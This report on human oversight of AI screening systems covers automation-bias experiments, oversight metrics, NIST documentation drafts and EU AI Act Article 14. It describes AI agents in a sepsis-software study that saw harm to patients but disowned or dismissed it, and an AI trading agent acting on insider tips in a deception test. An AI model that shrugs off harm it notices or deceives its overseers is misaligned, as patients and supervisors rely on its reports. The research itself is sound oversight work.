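The Ohio State group calls its method Joint Activity Testing. At a minimum, testers must evaluate people and the algorithm together and include cases in which the algorithm performs well, moderately and badly. They report the results separately for each level of performance. The researchers also warn against just fixing each failure that a test finds. No test covers every failure, so they want evaluations to help people recognise and recover from unexpected ones.

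Joint Activity Testing is slower and more expensive than running an algorithm on stored data, and it takes expertise to plan. Most of the group's earlier studies had only 20 to 30 participants. A screening programme could still use the basic design by giving its reviewers cases that include known misses and false alarms.

### Better on average, worse at catching errors

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks people do when checking AI systems, such as judging whether an AI's message was deceptive or deciding whether a household robot should refuse an unsafe task. The researchers recruited 416 people online, who made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items. For each item, three people answered without help, three with one kind of AI assistance and three with another. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the group's answer.

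In one kind of assistance, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

People were right on 62.5% of items without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's candidates and 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions. Gemini's help looks mildly useful overall, but the results differ when the items are split by whether Gemini was right when it answered alone. The table converts the published percentages into counts per 1,000 items.

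| | Items | People right without help | People right with Gemini's help | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini wrong | 366 | 132 | 80 | −52 |
| Gemini right | 634 | 493 | 565 | +72 |
| All items | 1,000 | 625 | 645 | +20 |

With help, people's answers matched Gemini's more closely. Gemini was right more often than wrong, so this raised their overall accuracy, but they also repeated more of its errors. The bottom row is more relevant to an employer who wants accurate answers, and the top row, where corrections fell by about two-fifths, to one who wants people to check Gemini.

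The assisted groups were also only slightly more accurate than Gemini alone, with 645 right answers against 634. Unaided people were right on 132 of the questions Gemini got wrong, so always choosing correctly between their answers and Gemini's would give 766 right answers. With assisted people, the maximum is 714. Shi and colleagues tried many automatic rules for choosing between the human and AI answers. Across 260 combinations of task, model and confidence measure, even the rule that turned out best for each combination was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better of the two sources alone.

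Sonnet's candidates had a similar effect. On items that Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In the deception task, when the right answer was listed but Sonnet had ranked a wrong one first, people who picked a listed candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time. They could not see which candidate Sonnet had ranked first, so they weren't simply following its ranking. Its reasons for the wrong answer may have been more persuasive than those for the right one.

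In one deception case, an AI trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips and told its manager what role the tips had played. Three unaided people correctly judged that the report was not deceptive. Three others saw Sonnet's argument that the report was deceptive, and all three agreed with Sonnet, although they reported less confidence than the unaided group.

The robot task most resembles screening, since people had to pick out dangerous plans. They recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates and 84.9% with Gemini's questions. With help, they also approved more of the safe plans, so in screening terms assistance lowered both sensitivity and the false alarm rate.

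Shi and colleagues did not establish that people were randomly assigned to the three conditions, so differences between the groups may explain part of the results. For two sets of questions, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting people, so people may have received worse advice than the comparison implies. The researchers also chose tasks that are difficult for AI models. A good screening system would make far fewer errors, and its reviewers would usually have more training than online workers.

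The results also depended heavily on the task. Both kinds of assistance raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about bias, but Sonnet's candidates lowered it by 26 points on factual questions. On cultural questions, most of the apparent benefit of Gemini's help initially came from a data-processing error, which the researchers later corrected. Their software had discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers because of their format, but only 0.08% of the answers given with Gemini's help.

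### Wrong advice and missing marks in radiology

Wrong advice also affects radiologists, despite their years of training. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

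| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop may reflect help from right suggestions as well as harm from wrong ones. A wrong rating would not always change the decision to recall a woman, and no real patient depended on the ratings. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use. The experiment is therefore good evidence that radiologists follow wrong advice, but a poor guide to how often this happens in a clinic.

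Experience clearly helped in this experiment, but the Ohio State researchers write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. Both findings can hold if experience helps on average but individuals vary a lot. Either way, a programme can't assume that senior staff will catch the errors, since even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

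In screening, the AI's more dangerous error is often failing to mark a problem. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's health service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eyes. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The same people read the same images both ways, so the difficulty of the cases can't explain the drop. Strigini and colleagues could not rule out that explanation from ordinary records. However, the study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

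A fall of that size would remove much of the benefit of having a human reader. If an AI misses 20% of cancers and the reader catches 71% of those, both miss 5.8% of all cancers. If the reader catches only 39%, the figure rises to 12.2%. A hospital that used the reader's unaided performance to predict how many cancers both would miss would expect fewer than half the actual number.

People may respond similarly to bad advice from other people. In another experiment, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Replacing the AI with a colleague might therefore not solve the problem if the second reader sees the first one's opinion.

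Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. In a randomised trial, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference well within the range of chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the physicians gained so little. They may have written poor prompts, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a more accurate one would help little if people rejected its correct answers.

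### Unaided detection after routine AI use

People who work with an AI for months may also get worse at the task without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one piece of direct evidence for this, a 2025 study of colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the video. In one randomised trial, doctors using such software found an adenoma in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it.

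The 2025 study compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced the software into routine practice. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found one in about 184 of the later patients, or 39 more. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

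But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the AI's effect from anything else that changed over the same period. The later patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or detection may vary with the season. The researchers still found a lower rate after adjusting for differences between patients and procedures, but they could only adjust for what the records contained. They also had no comparable centres that didn't introduce AI, so they could not tell whether detection was falling elsewhere too.

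Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may have searched less carefully because they had grown used to the software's help, rather than because they had lost skill. In that case, a reminder or a few weeks without the software might restore their performance. Three months of follow-up can't distinguish a temporary change of habit from a lasting loss of skill. A stronger study would introduce the software at randomly chosen times in different centres, measure unaided detection in all of them throughout, and later withdraw the software for a while to see whether detection recovered.

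Unaided skill matters in screening because a programme depends on it when the software fails or goes offline. Regular sessions without AI would at least let the programme measure whether that skill was declining. The study does not show how many sessions would be enough to preserve it.

### Remedies and how well researchers have tested them

A reviewer who records an answer before seeing the AI's output can't simply copy it. Shi and colleagues suggest this order but did not test it. The MASAI trial used a version of it. Its readers looked at each mammogram without the software's marks and then with them, according to Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. All readers in the AI group followed that order, so the trial can't show whether it helped them catch the software's errors.

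Judging first also doesn't fit every pipeline. An airport operator who sees only flagged bags knows the machine's verdict before looking at the image. To hide the verdict, the airport would have to mix in bags that the machine had cleared, so operators would review more images.

Another approach is to show people the AI's evidence but not its conclusion. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking study in which people relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw its search results without its verdict. Results were less encouraging for the similar Ohio State annotations. When the annotations appeared without a prediction, they helped and harmed participants in the same pattern as the predictions did, but less strongly.

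Software can also flag results that reviewers should not rely on. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a study presented at a radiology conference in Chicago. The software sorted mammograms into three zones: reliably positive, reliably negative, and uncertain, where radiologists should rely on their own judgement. Average sensitivity was 61.7% without AI, 73.3% with standard AI, and about 95% with the three zones, though Hall also gives the last figure as 93%.

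That is a large improvement, but it comes from an artificial test. Without AI, about a third of the women whom readers cleared had cancer, so cancers were far more common than in ordinary screening. The researchers found no significant difference in specificity or overall accuracy (AUC). Readers may therefore have become more willing to call a case suspicious, raising false alarms by an amount the study was too small to detect. Hall does not report how often readers corrected the AI when it was wrong.

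A warning about uncertainty can't help with errors that the AI makes confidently. In the robot task, one of Shi and colleagues' automatic rules used the person's answer only when the person was more confident than the model. Sonnet wrongly approved 39 unsafe tasks in all five of its answers. People had correctly refused these tasks, but the rule kept Sonnet's answer each time because its five answers agreed. A display that told reviewers to trust confident outputs could have the same effect.

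**Training and planted errors.** In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI received suggestions from a language model. For half of them, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six cases. Those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others, so the training did not fully protect them. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

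The seeded errors in this trial and the wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment were meant to measure physicians' performance, not improve it. To test whether seeding helps people catch mistakes, researchers would plant errors over several weeks, tell one group about each error afterwards and compare how often both groups caught new ones. They would also have to count how often people rejected correct outputs, since frequent fake errors might teach people to distrust the AI in general.

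Giving reviewers more time may not help them catch mistakes. Shi and colleagues found that large increases in completion time did not consistently improve accuracy. In one case, three people using Gemini took between 57 and 347 seconds and all chose the wrong answer, while unaided people took 27 to 80 seconds and all chose the right one. The people using Gemini may have spent much of the extra time reading its questions instead of looking for mistakes.

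This is weak evidence against longer reviews in general, because people chose their own pace and may have spent longer on harder items. A proper test would randomly assign time limits or caseloads and count how many AI errors people corrected under each. None of the experiments above did that, so they can't be used to set a maximum number of cases per hour.

### Measuring oversight

These experiments suggest two basic measures. The correction rate, *c*, is the share of the AI's errors that people correct. The wrongful overturn rate, *w*, is the share of the AI's correct outputs that people replace with wrong ones. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases and the person has the final say,

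final accuracy = a × (1 − w) + (1 − a) × c.

Human review therefore improves on the AI alone only if

(1 − a) × c > a × w.

In the Gemini table, unaided people had a correction rate of 36% (132 ÷ 366) and a wrongful overturn rate of 22% (141 ÷ 634). They hadn't seen Gemini's answers, so these are the rates that would result if their answers replaced Gemini's. With assistance, the correction rate fell to 22% and the wrongful overturn rate to 11%. Reporting only the fall in wrongful overturns would make the assistance look like a clear success.

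The condition becomes harder to meet as the AI improves. If an AI is right 99% of the time and people correct half of its errors, they must wrongly overturn fewer than about one in 200 correct outputs, or review will lower accuracy. Review can still be worthwhile even then, because a needless bag search and a missed bomb count equally as errors when accuracy is calculated. Programmes should therefore calculate both rates separately for flagged and unflagged cases. The airport operators in San Francisco, for instance, corrected nearly all of the machine's false alarms but none of its misses.

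Measuring the correction rate takes many errors. If an AI is wrong in 1% of cases, 5,000 ordinary cases contain about 50 errors, which is enough to measure a correction rate near 50% only to within about 14 percentage points. Testers can plant more errors, but these need to resemble the AI's real ones, including those it makes with high confidence.

Some decisions are hard to count in either rate. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) argues that clinicians often do something other than fully accept or fully reject an AI's recommendation. A doctor who doubts a reassuring score might order another test instead of overruling it. Testers need to decide beforehand whether ordering the test counts as a correction, and it probably should if the test would reveal the disease in time.

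The third thing to measure is how long people take to intervene. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of research in nursing, lists response timeliness among the outcomes evaluators may need to track, along with workload and overrides. Time to intervene could be measured from when a reviewer first has the evidence of an error to when the correction takes effect. The Ohio State ratings of concern and the radiologists' ratings of mammograms don't measure this, because nobody had to stop or reverse anything.

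Experiments are better scored by the share of errors that people correct before the harm becomes hard to undo than by the average time a correction takes. The average can be misleading because it leaves out errors that nobody corrects. Suppose one team corrects eight of ten errors in an average of five minutes, and another corrects two of ten in an average of one minute. The second team looks faster but leaves eight errors uncorrected. The deadline for a correction is loading the aircraft for a suitcase, shipping the molecule for a DNA order, and sending the all-clear letter for a mammogram.

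Supervisors need a similar measure for the whole system, because some failures are invisible in individual cases. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anybody had evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw one alert at a time and could not have worked out either figure from their own patients. For a failure like this, time to intervene runs from the day the model goes into use until somebody changes it or switches it off. It depends mainly on how soon somebody compares the model's output with patients' outcomes.

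## Documenting how a system was tested: the NIST drafts

To judge the Epic Sepsis Model against patients' outcomes, researchers had to know which version was running, what threshold it used and which patients counted as having sepsis. Anyone interpreting a test score needs the same kind of detail. Suppose a vendor advertises airport software that detects 97% of weapons. A buyer who doesn't know the method can't check that figure, since the vendor may have left out the bags for which the software gave no answer. Another laboratory can't repeat the test without the images and the threshold. And nobody can fairly compare the product with a rival that scored 94%, because the rival may have been tested on harder bags.

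NIST separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, as Jamison (2026) explains in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*. For example, a company that flags 194 of the 200 dangerous sequences in NIST's monthly DNA test has a sensitivity of exactly 97% on those sequences. If the 200 were a fair sample, its sensitivity on similar sequences could be anywhere from about 94% to 99%.

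### Four terms at one airport

NIST is writing two documents that could help, one on testing AI and one on documenting it. These "zero drafts" are preliminary texts that NIST develops with public comments and then hands to the committees that write formal standards. The published outline for the testing document, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), defines four terms that people often mix up. The last column of the table applies them to an airport buying weapon-detection software.

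| Term | Meaning | At the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Any documented judgement of how far something meets set criteria | Compare three products, partly by interviewing officers |
| Testing | One method of evaluation, which measures something by a strict, repeatable procedure | Run the software on 500 stored images and count the weapons it flags |
| Verification | An evaluation of whether the product meets its specification | Check that it flags 95% of the weapons listed in the contract |
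| Validation | An evaluation of whether the product suits its intended use | Check that it helps this airport's officers keep weapons off aircraft |

A product can pass verification and fail validation. For example, the contract might not list ceramic knives, or officers might clear bags that the software correctly flags, as some operators did in San Francisco. A vendor needs only the specification to verify its software, but validating it requires knowledge of the airport, including its scanners, passengers and staff.

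NIST also warns against defining the objective too narrowly. A company that sets out to measure a system's security but examines only the model will learn nothing about the infrastructure the model runs on. Its report may be accurate about the model and still mislead a buyer who wants to know whether the whole system is secure.

### Why AI is hard to test in parts

NIST argues that AI systems are often hard to test piece by piece because they are complex at three levels and problems at each level carry over to the levels above.

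Even a single component is complex. Nobody can readily analyse how a large model reaches a particular output, and its training data may be secret or too extensive to review. A tester can count the model's errors on a set of bags but can't rule out an error on the next bag by inspecting how the model works.

Interactions between components add more complexity. If a model behaves unpredictably, engineers can't easily work out how it will affect the software built on top of it. The people who could work it out are also spread across several companies. The developer may not know how resellers and customers use the model, and the customer doesn't understand the model itself.

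The third kind arises between the system and people. Components can influence each other in several directions at once, and people change their behaviour in response to what the components do. A part that works well in one evaluation may therefore work badly when different people use it. NIST has a separate draft on automated benchmarks, but *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that such benchmarks are less effective for evaluations that involve a human.

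NIST concludes that testers often have to adapt unit and integration tests, or struggle to apply them at all, but it does not call them useless. Part of its argument supports them, because the number of situations to test grows explosively with complexity, while budgets don't. With three phones and three kinds of lighting or capture, the 3,024 software combinations in the first DHS identity demonstration would become 27,216. Testing each one on 300 honest users would take more than eight million checks. Component tests can at least reduce that number by eliminating products that fail on their own.

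Tests of individual parts also help testers locate a fault that a whole-system test has revealed, as long as the fault lies inside one part. If the fault comes from an interaction between parts, such as officers becoming less careful because the software is usually right, every part may pass its own test, and testers have to trace the fault through the saved output of each step.

### Nine AI agents and a sepsis pipeline

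A pipeline can also fail because everybody tests their own part and nobody tests the whole thing. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning AI Teams*, using AI agents that wrote software for deciding which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. The agents had 400 synthetic patient records to work with, and the researchers tested the finished software on 100 other synthetic records, 28 of them for patients with sepsis.

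In some runs, one agent built everything. In others, a project manager agent divided the job into eight modules and gave each to a separate coding agent, and the coding agents couldn't message each other. All nine agents ran on the same model. The researchers repeated the experiment with five of Anthropic's Claude models, usually about 30 times for each model and arrangement.

The instructions called for a sensitivity of at least 95% and an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient, but no software could meet both goals. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Finding 95% of the sepsis cases means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. Staying within $1,000 means treating at most 14, which limits sensitivity to 50%. The builders therefore had to decide how many deaths to risk in order to save money.

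Teams usually made worse choices for patients than lone agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the teams' software had a sensitivity about 59 percentage points lower than the lone agents', which means it missed 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other models but only 1 and 5 points for the two least capable.

To find out why, the researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the software end to end. This meant running the integrated pipeline as it would run in use, on real data from the task, and looking at the resulting decisions. Reading another agent's results didn't count. The model also recorded whether any agent had noticed harm to patients and, if so, whether that agent had tried to fix it.

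Teams of Mythos Preview agents ran such tests less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. Some agents said the problem was someone else's to fix, some argued that it didn't need fixing, and some just carried on. An agent responsible for one module could finish it correctly without seeing that the combined software was sending sepsis patients home.

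The table shows how much each arrangement raised sensitivity compared with the ordinary team, averaged across the five models. The last column shows the gain left after statistically adjusting for testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain in sensitivity (points) | Gain after adjustment (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
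| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both | 31.8 | 12.0 |

For the lone agent, adjusting for testing alone reduces the gain only from 24.1 to 18.4 points. Most of the total reduction comes from adjusting for whether the agent tried to fix the harm. In the same analysis, teams that tested, saw harm and did nothing scored about 8 points lower than teams that never tested, while those that also tried to fix it scored about 28 points higher. Agents were more likely to notice harm when the software was bad, so looking at the results presumably didn't cause the lower scores.

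The safety lead was one of the eight coding agents, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. The safety document stated system-wide requirements and was written by the project manager before dividing the work. It made the agents more cautious but didn't make them test more. Only the lead and the document together worked reliably. Having agents review each other's modules didn't close the gap, and neither did telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety. This combination also worked fairly well in a second task, recommending news articles, but there the three behaviours explained much less of the gap.

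The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so the arrangements did cause the differences in sensitivity. They didn't randomly assign testing and fixing, so how much those explain the differences is less certain. The model that read the transcripts also knew each run's final sensitivity, which could have influenced its judgements, although it had to quote evidence for each one. All the agents were Claude models, so the result may not apply to other AI models or to human engineers. The result is still a good reason for a test record to name the person who ran the complete pipeline and had the authority to change it, because a file of eight approved modules would have looked complete without that information.

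### What the documentation draft requires

NIST's other document, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), is further along. It provides one template for describing a dataset and another for describing a model. Each template lists fields, such as intended use, training and evaluation. A document must include the required fields to conform to the standard. It should normally include the recommended fields too, but it can conform without them.

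The basic model template has eight fields, and the only required one identifies the model. Evaluation is optional. NIST kept this template loose so that it would suit every kind of organisation, and added a more detailed version, called the default profile. That version covers test results as follows:

| Information about the model's evaluation | Status in the default profile |
|---|---|
| Methods | Recommended |
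| Measures and results | Recommended |
| Limitations that the evaluation revealed | Recommended if users might not see them |
| Evaluation by outsiders | Optional |
| Reliability of the results, including confidence intervals | Optional |

A vendor could therefore publish a fully conforming document for a weapon detector with no test results, or report a sensitivity of 97% without stating whether the test used 30 weapons or 3,000. The profile is stricter about datasets. If a dataset has a defined use, the document must describe how somebody checked its quality and suitability. It is odd that the profile doesn't require this for the model, which makes the decisions.

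The draft lets anyone tighten the rules by writing a profile for a particular sector or level of risk. A profile can make optional fields compulsory and add new ones. An aviation regulator, for example, could write one that requires error rates, intervals and the number of test items for baggage software.

A bigger problem for screening is that the draft covers only datasets and models. Amironesei and Dunietz define a model as its architecture and parameters, and leave out components that process its output. That definition excludes the officer who responds to an alarm and, arguably, the score threshold that triggers it. They say they left out whole systems because documentation of them is less mature, and because they found no principled way to include only some of the extra components.

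That is a fair reason not to standardise system documentation yet, but a screening pipeline's results depend heavily on the parts the draft leaves out. In the MASAI trial, a single rule about scores determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, and even a perfect description of the model would not have included that rule.

### Comments and progress

NIST's original topic included systems, but its 2025 outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets*, proposed a narrower scope that left them out. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the Center, a digital rights group, objected because many of the biggest risks come from the way components interact. The group pointed to several existing research frameworks for documenting systems and asked NIST to commit to the subject in future. The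 2026 draft keeps the narrower scope and leaves whole systems to future work.

Industry groups had other concerns. BSA (2025), which represents software companies, wanted tiered documentation, protection for proprietary information and compatibility with existing transparency efforts. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) praised the outline for distinguishing between audiences and asked for a practical framework that works at different scales. TechNet (2025), a technology trade group, commented on the testing outline and welcomed an overarching framework.

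The request for secrecy has some merit in screening. Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge that test results can help attackers as well as buyers, and they expect public documents to contain less than those for customers or regulators. But secrecy also protects weak products. The FAA compromised by publishing results as percentages of a classified limit, which still let outsiders discover that operators were dismissing correct alarms.

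Neither document is a standard yet. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes the documentation draft as the project's first. NIST accepted comments until September 16, 2026, and said the next version might be the final one. The testing document was still an outline when NIST updated its project page on July 30, although Dunietz's slides in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* show that the agency was working on a full text.

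NIST plans to submit both drafts to the US committee that works on international AI standards. If the international committee takes them up, NIST will be one of many contributors, and the text may change. Any resulting standard would be voluntary, unlike the documentation that the EU requires for high-risk systems. ISO/IEC already has a draft specification on verifying and validating AI systems that covers how AI and non-AI components interact, so the eventual standards may be broader than NIST's documentation draft.

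NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), another draft on testing, was published in August 2026 and is easy to confuse with the zero draft. It sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals, and is meant to measure real-world effects. Comments closed on October 6. People searching for these documents may also need to know that NIST now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, because of an executive order in September, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026).

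### A stricter model from medicine

Medical researchers have a more demanding checklist called STARD (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy), which lists 30 things that a study of a diagnostic test should report. *Nature Medicine* published STARD-AI, a version for AI, in 2025. It adds or modifies 18 items, which cover the datasets, the AI and how researchers evaluated it, and possible bias against particular groups.

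STARD asks for the threshold and whether the researchers chose it beforehand. This lets readers spot when researchers picked the threshold that worked best on their own test data, as happened in two of the breast screening studies. It also asks whether the people reading the test knew the true diagnosis, and how the researchers handled missing or unclear results. Each accuracy figure should come with a measure of its precision, such as a 95% confidence interval. STARD also asks for a table of raw counts comparing the test results with the reference standard, so that readers can recalculate sensitivity and specificity themselves.

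The checklist can be stricter than NIST's draft because everyone who uses it is reporting the same kind of study, whereas NIST's templates have to suit both chatbots and cancer detectors. But it is only a reporting guideline, so journals have to enforce it, and a badly designed study can still report every item honestly. It also doesn't cover everything a screening programme needs to know, such as how often staff override the AI in routine use.

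### A specimen test record

The invented record below combines STARD's precision with the system details that NIST's draft leaves out. It describes software that flags cabin bags and an officer who sees only the flagged ones.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | Image software 4.2 on scanner model B |
| Threshold | A score of 0.60, which the vendor fixed before the test |
| Data source and dates | 300 bags with a dummy weapon and 3,000 harmless lost bags, all scanned in one airport lane between March 2 and 27, 2026 |
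| Reference standard | Testers planted the weapons, and two people searched every lost bag by hand |
| Missing results | The software gave no answer for 15 bags, including 3 with a weapon. All 15 went to an officer and count as flagged |
| Reviewer instructions | Twelve regular officers worked alone with no time limit. They had to send any bag they couldn't clear to a search. They knew it was a test |
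| Failures | 49 weapons got through. The software missed 21, including 14 of 60 ceramic knives, and officers cleared the other 28 |
| Overrides | Officers cleared 256 of 519 flagged bags. They were right about 228 and wrong about 28 |
| Known gaps | One lane and few officers. More than half of the flagged bags held a weapon. Nobody tried to hide a weapon from the software |
| Person responsible | The airport's screening manager, who ran the full pipeline and can stop its use |

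The results give counts as well as rates. The intervals are 95% intervals by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions.

| Measure | Count | Rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's component test of version 4.1: weapons flagged | 485 of 500 | 97.0% | 95.1–98.2% |
| Software in the lane: weapons flagged | 279 of 300 | 93.0% | 89.5–95.4% |
| Officers: flagged weapons stopped | 251 of 279 | 90.0% | 85.9–93.0% |
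| Whole system: weapons stopped | 251 of 300 | 83.7% | 79.1–87.4% |
| Software in the lane: harmless bags flagged | 240 of 3,000 | 8.0% | 7.1–9.0% |
| Whole system: harmless bags searched | 12 of 3,000 | 0.4% | 0.2–0.7% |

A buyer who saw only the vendor's figure would expect the airport to miss 3% of weapons, but it missed 16%. The separate counts help the airport decide what to fix. Perfect software with the same officers would stop about 90% of weapons, and perfect officers with the same software would stop 93%, so improving the officers' work could help slightly more.

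The problem with ceramic knives may be easier to fix. The testers kept the images, so they can run all 60 through the older version of the software. Suppose it flags 56 knives, compared with 46 for the new version. Then the update probably made the software worse at finding ceramic knives. The vendor's 97% couldn't have revealed this because it came from the older version. The whole-system test showed that weapons were getting through, but the testers needed a component test to trace some of those misses to the update. They have to run all 60 images because rerunning only the 14 that the new version missed could make the older version look better than it is.

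The known gaps affect how much a reader should trust the other entries. With so many weapons among the flagged bags, the officers were probably more alert than usual, so 90% is likely too high. The intervals are calculated as if every decision were independent, but only twelve officers made them, so the true uncertainty is larger than the table shows. If two of those officers were unusually careless, for example, another twelve could produce quite a different result.

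NIST's draft has fields for the software version, the test data and the software's own results. It has none for the reviewers' instructions, the overrides or the whole-system rate, although an organisation may add its own fields. The airport shouldn't publish the full record, because an attacker could learn from it that a ceramic knife is more likely to get through. It could give the full record to the regulator and the vendor, and publish the whole-system rate with its interval and the number of weapons tested.

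## Human oversight as a legal duty: the EU AI Act

NIST's templates are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, requires test records and human oversight for "high-risk" AI systems. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the current text is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The amendment kept the duties on oversight, accuracy and competent staff but postponed them, so they do not apply yet.

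The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. In breast screening, the provider is the software company and the deployer is the hospital. A system is high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or remote face recognition. It is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment. Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, according to draft European Commission guidelines described in Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Commission had not finalised the guidelines by November 20.

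### The five duties in Article 14

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. A provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so the Act doesn't require a person to look at every case. As far as appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to do five things.

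The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, and to monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected performance. In the invented airport record in the last section, officers would need to know that the software often misses ceramic knives. Monitoring is harder, because a loss of sensitivity barely shows in alarm counts. The provider would have to supply a way to test the software regularly on known dangers.

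Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a weak requirement, because people who know about the bias can still follow wrong advice. In one trial described earlier, even physicians with AI training reasoned less accurately when a language model made serious errors. A provider might meet the duty with an on-screen warning that doesn't change anyone's decisions.

The duty to interpret the output correctly is more practical. In Larsen and colleagues' Norwegian data, for example, version 1.7 of the mammography software Transpara gave its top score of 10 to 11,963 examinations, of which 732 (about 6%) involved a cancer found at screening or before the next round. A radiologist who took a score of 10 to mean that cancer was nearly certain would be badly wrong, so the provider's instructions have to explain the scale.

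Fourth, overseers must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. But Article 14 doesn't settle whether alarm-only viewing at an airport, where nobody looks at the bags that the software clears, counts as effective oversight.

Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the system or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. In screening, a safe halt depends on the deployer's spare staff as well as the provider's stop button, because people have to take over the software's work. If an airport's software stops, officers have to look at every image themselves or hold the bags. A hospital that has used AI triage to cut its reading workload by 44%, as in the MASAI trial, has to find second readers again.

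*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises these duties as things that oversight staff should be able to do. The Act itself sets them as conditions on the product. The provider must deliver a system that enables people to do these things, which is different from showing that people do them.

### Two people for a remote face match

Article 14 adds a rule for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people without their active involvement, typically by comparing their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it.

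This is a serial arrangement. Suppose each reviewer confirms 90% of true matches and 10% of false ones. If their errors are independent, both will confirm 81% of true matches and only 1% of false ones. The rule therefore protects people from wrongful identification but lets more wanted people go. If the second reviewer just copies the first, the rates return to 90% and 10% and the protection disappears, so the word "separately" is essential. The system's logs must also identify the people who verified the result, so an inspector could at least check that there were two.

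The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Since police and border agencies are obvious users of remote face recognition, this exception could remove much of the rule's practical effect. For searches that are not done in real time, such as those of recorded footage, police still may not take a decision that harms a person's legal position based solely on the system's output.

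### Accuracy, logs, signed reports and competent staff

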